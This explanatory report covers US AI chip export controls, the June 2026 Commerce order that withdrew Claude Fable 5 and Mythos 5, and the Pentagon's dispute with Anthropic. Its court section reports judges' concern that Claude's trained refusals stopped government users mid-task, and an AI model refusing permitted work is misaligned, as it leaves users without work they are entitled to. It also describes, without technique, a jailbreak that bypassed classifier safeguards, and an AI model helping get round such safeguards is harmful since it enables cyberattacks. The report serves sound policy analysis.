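The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. By then, the Commerce Department had already used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

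The US government moved from refusing chip sales to China to bargaining over them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia in an "is-informed letter" that the H20 needed a licence. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without a public rule. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. President Trump then approved sales of the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure.

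The H200 licences require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. Nvidia must certify that American buyers have enough supply, and shipments to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures and must not use the chips for military purposes. The US government collects its 25 per cent as an import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing. This revenue gives it a reason to approve more of the sales that it restricts on security grounds. Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

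### The position in December 2026

Until November, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also applies to owners who import chips for another purpose and later start renting them to such companies.

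The threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance" according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of a frontier training cluster. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, those chips would take over a year to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger the EU's notification duty. But they could run about twenty copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the rule restricts running models as well as training them.

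Commercial systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that these do not pose the same threat, but the same chips can often run restricted systems too. To apply the exemption, officials would need to know what a tenant was running, which Ansari says current controls can't verify.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

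Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than 50 years, but it had not yet voted on this year's final text.

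The most important of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would still allow case-by-case sales of the H200, one generation older. A second measure, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved them into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026).

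The third measure, the Chip Security Act, is aimed at smuggling. It would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. One option is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Another option is periodic inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could prepare for scheduled visits by moving chips in or out. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of preparation. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill gives officials up to a year to impose even the first requirements.

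### Nvidia and Washington

Nvidia has to carry out the American controls, and it has lobbied hard against them. China supplied about 13 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He met Trump in July, shortly before the administration said it would again allow sales of the H20 chip to China.

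Nvidia and its rival AMD later lobbied the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profit could override national security, and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations.

In November Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later and, citing US government input, said his return posed no national security risk. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the president took credit for the decision.

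At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

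*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule on rented compute the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is odd for an agency to announce this about its own rule, and the announcement suggests that other parts of the government wanted a stricter policy than the Commerce Department had produced. Nvidia could not stop this rule, though it can evidently win concessions from an administration.

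### Whether denial works

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. By Epoch AI's figures, they owned about a million H100-equivalents in total, slightly less than Anthropic alone was using.

Huawei has replaced part of the missing supply. During 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by theoretical speed, largely because official Nvidia exports had paused. But it did not make enough chips to stop China's share from falling. Its Chinese manufacturer has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and tends to ruin more chips. Huawei also struggles to obtain enough HBM. Some of the processors in its AI chips came from Taiwan until TSMC cut off an intermediary in 2024. Foundries must now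 presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so.

Smuggling adds a meaningful but limited number of chips to China's supply. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. Even if all 100,000 were H100s, the more powerful of the two, they would add only about a tenth to the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own. Reports from 2025 describe further shipments worth several billion dollars. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the American hyperscalers.

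Nobody has published a comparably firm estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting could matter more than smuggling, because a tenant can use a large, well-maintained cluster without hiding the chips. The effects of the November rule will not be clear until after the February deadline.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. In early December the best open-weight model, from Moonshot, was about three months behind the closed frontier on a general index. That is a much shorter lag than one would expect from the difference in compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a developer with an eighth of its rival's training compute should take two years to match the rival's current model. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference in other ways, probably by using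 published research, distillation and rented chips, and by devoting more of their own compute to a few important training runs.

People who support the controls argue that Chinese developers would be level or ahead without them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. General indexes may also miss important weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of success. The most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. A country with few chips can also run fewer copies of its models, however good each copy is.

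Opponents reply that a lag of a few months is a poor return for giving up a large market. They also argue that the controls guarantee Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips, and that this revenue funds the development of a competitor. Huang has often made this case, and Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted it, but that doesn't make it wrong. If Huawei and its suppliers eventually match TSMC, the controls will have contributed to the United States losing its chokepoint.

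The evidence so far supports a limited version of the supporters' claim. The controls have very probably reduced how much compute China has, since Huawei can't yet meet the demand that Nvidia is forbidden to meet. They have not stopped Chinese companies from building models near the frontier. Nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unlimited chips, so any estimate of how much the controls have delayed them is a guess. A shortage of compute may matter more as AI takes over research.

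### What the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have authority over a company that frontier developers can't easily replace, but none has a frontier developer of its own. In principle, each could hold back the next generation of models in the United States as well as in China.

If the Netherlands stopped all exports of EUV machines, the effect would be slow because TSMC could keep using the ones it has, though it would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. The Dutch government has used its power over exports mainly at American urging. In 2019, after a US lobbying campaign, it let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse, and it restricted some older machines from 2023. Its freedom to resist is limited because ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego, which gives the US government a legal basis for controlling the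 machines. The MATCH Act would add to the American pressure.

Taiwan could do more damage sooner, because a halt to TSMC's exports would cut off most new AI chips within months. But it would also devastate Taiwan's economy and anger the United States, which Taiwan relies on for weapons and for help in deterring a Chinese invasion. Even restricting chip exports to South Africa proved awkward. Taiwan did so in September 2025 in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended the restrictions two days later. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and under a trade deal announced in January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan's ability to withhold chips will shrink as more production moves there.

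A South Korean embargo on HBM would cause an immediate shortage, but American developers would still have one large supplier, Micron, so South Korea's leverage depends on how quickly Micron could expand. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, including sales of memory made in South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to import equipment for their large factories in China, and for 2026 the United States replaced their open-ended permission with annual approvals. South Korea would put those approvals at risk if it withheld memory from American companies.

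## The US order that withdrew two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two finished models, and their users lost access the same evening. Chip controls, by contrast, can take years to affect what a developer builds.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions on hacking, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers checked Fable's conversations for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier found such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in fewer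 than 5 per cent of sessions.

Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. A bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic warned at launch that preventing them completely was probably impossible.

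On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents chips to it, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

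Anthropic received the Commerce Department's is-informed letter at 5.21 p.m. In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He did not explain what evidence he had.

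The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed online.

### A serious bypass or a narrow flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein). The administration asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks complained that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

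Another official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued it if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. One person told Albergotti that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

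Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that it showed abilities widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it.

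According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding, when Anthropic later tested them. Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could also produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some outsiders supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received the Amazon report from the company, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the Amazon report misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

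The government and Anthropic agree that someone got past a safeguard, officials wanted the model withdrawn, and Anthropic refused. They disagree about how dangerous the flaw was and whether Anthropic also refused to fix it. Anthropic has the better public evidence on the danger, since it named the models it tested and the government has published nothing comparable. But those tests show only that this demonstration gave an attacker little, not how much further a determined attacker could have gone, and the British institute's early progress was a reason to worry about that.

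Both sides also had other interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the administration was already fighting the company over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington and met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

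Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable stayed offline. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They could choose Mythos's users from a list, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly.

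Lutnick lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

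Anthropic's own announcement went further, promising the government expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help the evaluators. It also offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily other people could find the technique. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle any of these questions.

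The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable back on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives 30 June as the end of the controls. Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable would return the next day, and confirmed on 1 July that it had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives 30 June as the date the public got Fable back, which is a day early.

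### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations the department administers under it. A company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the country. The deemed-export rule also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, and Lutnick's letter expressly covered such releases.

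Ordinary use of Fable does not fit easily into either category. A customer in Toronto who sends the model a question receives an answer, but the weights, architecture and source code stay on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. It took that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when it sent the letter. Harvard Law Review adds that the department said in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release its technology, and neither does potential access.

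Congress also seems to have thought the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

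Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers, so the government still has to show that using a model remotely is one. Section 744.22 also concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends is-informed letters to chip companies, but those letters concern specific buyers in China. In a letter of 18 June, House members warned that the action might set a precedent affecting other AI developers and their users (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

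Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the letter's full text was public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the government might control | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees with access to the file | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
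| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking equipment |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Poorly, unless a total ban is a justified precaution because the safeguards don't work |

*Harvard Law Review*'s essay, which appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical. Lutnick had named the models as the controlled items without mentioning particular answers, so the government would find it hard to rely on the second row of the table. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of questions and answers as a release of the model's technology. It also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for widely disseminated software. That exception seems to suit open-weight models better, because Fable's customers never received a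 copy.

The two analyses are closer than they appear. Rozenshtein also thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. When he calls the framework plausible, he means that the government could point to a real statute and a recognised procedure, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would have won in court.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. The first legal challenge came on 23 June from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and block its enforcement.

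Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and the president's emergency economic powers, which exclude "informational materials". Rasser thinks Legion's most important argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

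The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's claims. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court with little to cancel. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the defendant is likely to repeat what it did, and Lutnick had said he might. Whether the order was lawful remains unsettled, and the government can use the same theory again.

### What the government gained

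The government stopped both models in less than five hours, and Anthropic's own staff switched them off. An order like this is effective against a company with offices and employees in the United States, whatever a court might eventually decide about the law. This order also affected more people than its wording required, since Americans lost access to the models too.

The order did not let the government run either model. Federal agencies were among the institutions waiting for Mythos to return. After Lutnick gave permission on 26 June, Anthropic still had to restore each organisation's access.

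The government also could not repair Fable, because the people who could change the model worked for Anthropic. Anthropic trained the classifier that resolved the dispute, and government specialists tested it. For the first two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models their colleagues were trying to fix. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. That is enough to check a developer's work.

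Replacing the models would have been harder still. Users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, and many probably did. But an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. If that was true, the government had removed the best available tool for defending American networks and had no equally good replacement.

The order gave the government bargaining power. Fable came back with a change that officials wanted, and Anthropic promised them earlier access to future models. This was close to the power to compel, but it depended on Anthropic agreeing to do the work. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed its share sale. The government also wanted a quick settlement because,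 as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban might have shaken confidence in American AI companies generally. A developer with less to lose could have held out for longer.

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rasser proposes such a process, in which an independent agency could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy and issue a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Under this process, the government would have had options short of a shutdown, though it would still have needed Anthropic to write the patch.

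### Britain and revocable access

For countries without a frontier developer, the legal details matter less than how quickly the models became unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the state where the developer is based can revoke it "without regard to alliances". A customer's usual precautions against a supplier's failure don't help when the supplier is working properly but the law forbids it to provide the service. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier", and add that China could restrict its companies' future models in the same way.

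The United Kingdom is a good test of this argument because it is a close American ally with unusual expertise in AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and, by Rasser's figures, spends about ten times as much as its American counterpart. Its National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders need to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers. Britain still had no say on 12 June, and Christakis notes that Washington does not appear to have consulted or even warned its allies.

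Bracy reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off "the most advanced AI model on the planet". He said British researchers had been studying it, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

The immediate harm was probably small. Fable had been public for less than four days, so no hospital could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as a future one, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings. A similar order would do much more damage if a hospital or bank had spent two years building its systems around a model.

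Christakis disputes some politicians' description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included, and seemed content when it did. He argues that they singled out foreigners because the only tool immediately available was export control, which applies to foreign persons. The government had no obvious legal means of banning Americans from using an American model at home. The encryption controls of the 1990s likewise left Americans free to use encryption at home.

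He is probably right that nobody set out to punish Britain or France, but the foreign-person rule may have been more than a legal accident. Lutnick's stated reason was the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and Semafor reports that American officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Americans and foreigners also stopped having the same access on 26 June, when more than 100 American institutions became eligible to use Mythos again but British ones did not. On 30 June, with the order lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners.

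Christakis agrees that the dependence is real, and criticises the order for shutting out a British or French security team while doing nothing about an American criminal. He also disagrees that Europe is better off without such models, since its banks and hospitals need them to find weaknesses before attackers do. His argument about motive is compatible with Woodward and Rogoyski's argument about exposure, because a British hospital that loses its model has the same problem whether or not the US government was thinking about Britain.

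Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic capacity to run models, open-weight alternatives and shared regional projects. A guarantee from Anthropic would be little use on its own, because the company can't promise to disobey an American order. Britain would need one from the US government, which in June reserved the right to revoke its approval even of American institutions.

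## Military contracts, compulsion and public ownership

In June 2026 the US government could take Fable off the market, but it needed help from Anthropic's staff to change the model. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon barred the company from military work but still did not get those terms.

### The contract and the two refusals

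American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into its work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history of their dispute that both sides mostly accept. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its ordinary one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

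In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out the uses that worried him.

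The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supports the Pentagon's position. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business, but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

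Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the designation implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, while compulsion implied that it was too important to do without. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

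At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces and section 4713 of the law on government contracts.

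Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but no agreement followed. There is no public sign that Anthropic has since dropped either restriction.

### What the Pentagon's money could buy

Losing the July 2025 agreement was unlikely to change Anthropic's mind, because the contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said that by August 2025 its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so the contract could have supplied at most about 2 per cent of it, and less as the company grew. The whole $200 million would cover about five days of the rent that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX for computing power.

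Hegseth's wider ban was a much greater threat, because it made other companies choose between Anthropic and the military. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* gives the example of a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot and so could not have been a defence contractor under the ban. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

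Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. It made the estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, but the figure is plausible given how many large companies sell to the Pentagon. A judge suspended the ban within a month, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out if its customers had kept leaving.

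The Pentagon could do without Anthropic only if other developers would take its place. Hegseth told Amodei that "many other vendors" had never raised such concerns, and in January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had also made agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic.

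Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff in a memo that later leaked that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". Both men had commercial reasons to describe the deal as they did. If a contract mentions such principles but still leaves the Pentagon free to do anything lawful, the principles add little to what the law already requires.

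Officials still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April they discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A government that can buy adequate models elsewhere may still need the leading one for particular work, such as finding software flaws, and this gives the leading developer some bargaining power.

### Why the courts disagreed

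Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban in a district court in San Francisco. The cases ran in parallel, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the San Francisco judge's decisions.

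| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin suspends the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to suspend the section 4713 designation but speed up the case. |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The same three judges uphold the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. |

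In their April decision, the judges weighed harms but did not settle who was right. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were unwilling to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

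The later disagreement comes partly from differences in the statutes' wording. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. That language is easier to apply to a supplier with no hostile intent.

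In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas wrote that those refusals had stopped government users more than once, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what the military needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

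Lin interpreted similar events differently. In the best-documented refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the agency suspected malice. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the military operation. By August the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect.

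That concession is a problem for the majority in Washington. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and none can guarantee how a model will behave. If built-in refusals and unpredictability are enough to make a product a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could designate any of Anthropic's rivals on the same grounds. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

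Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so the statutes' wording can't explain why they disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and to Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

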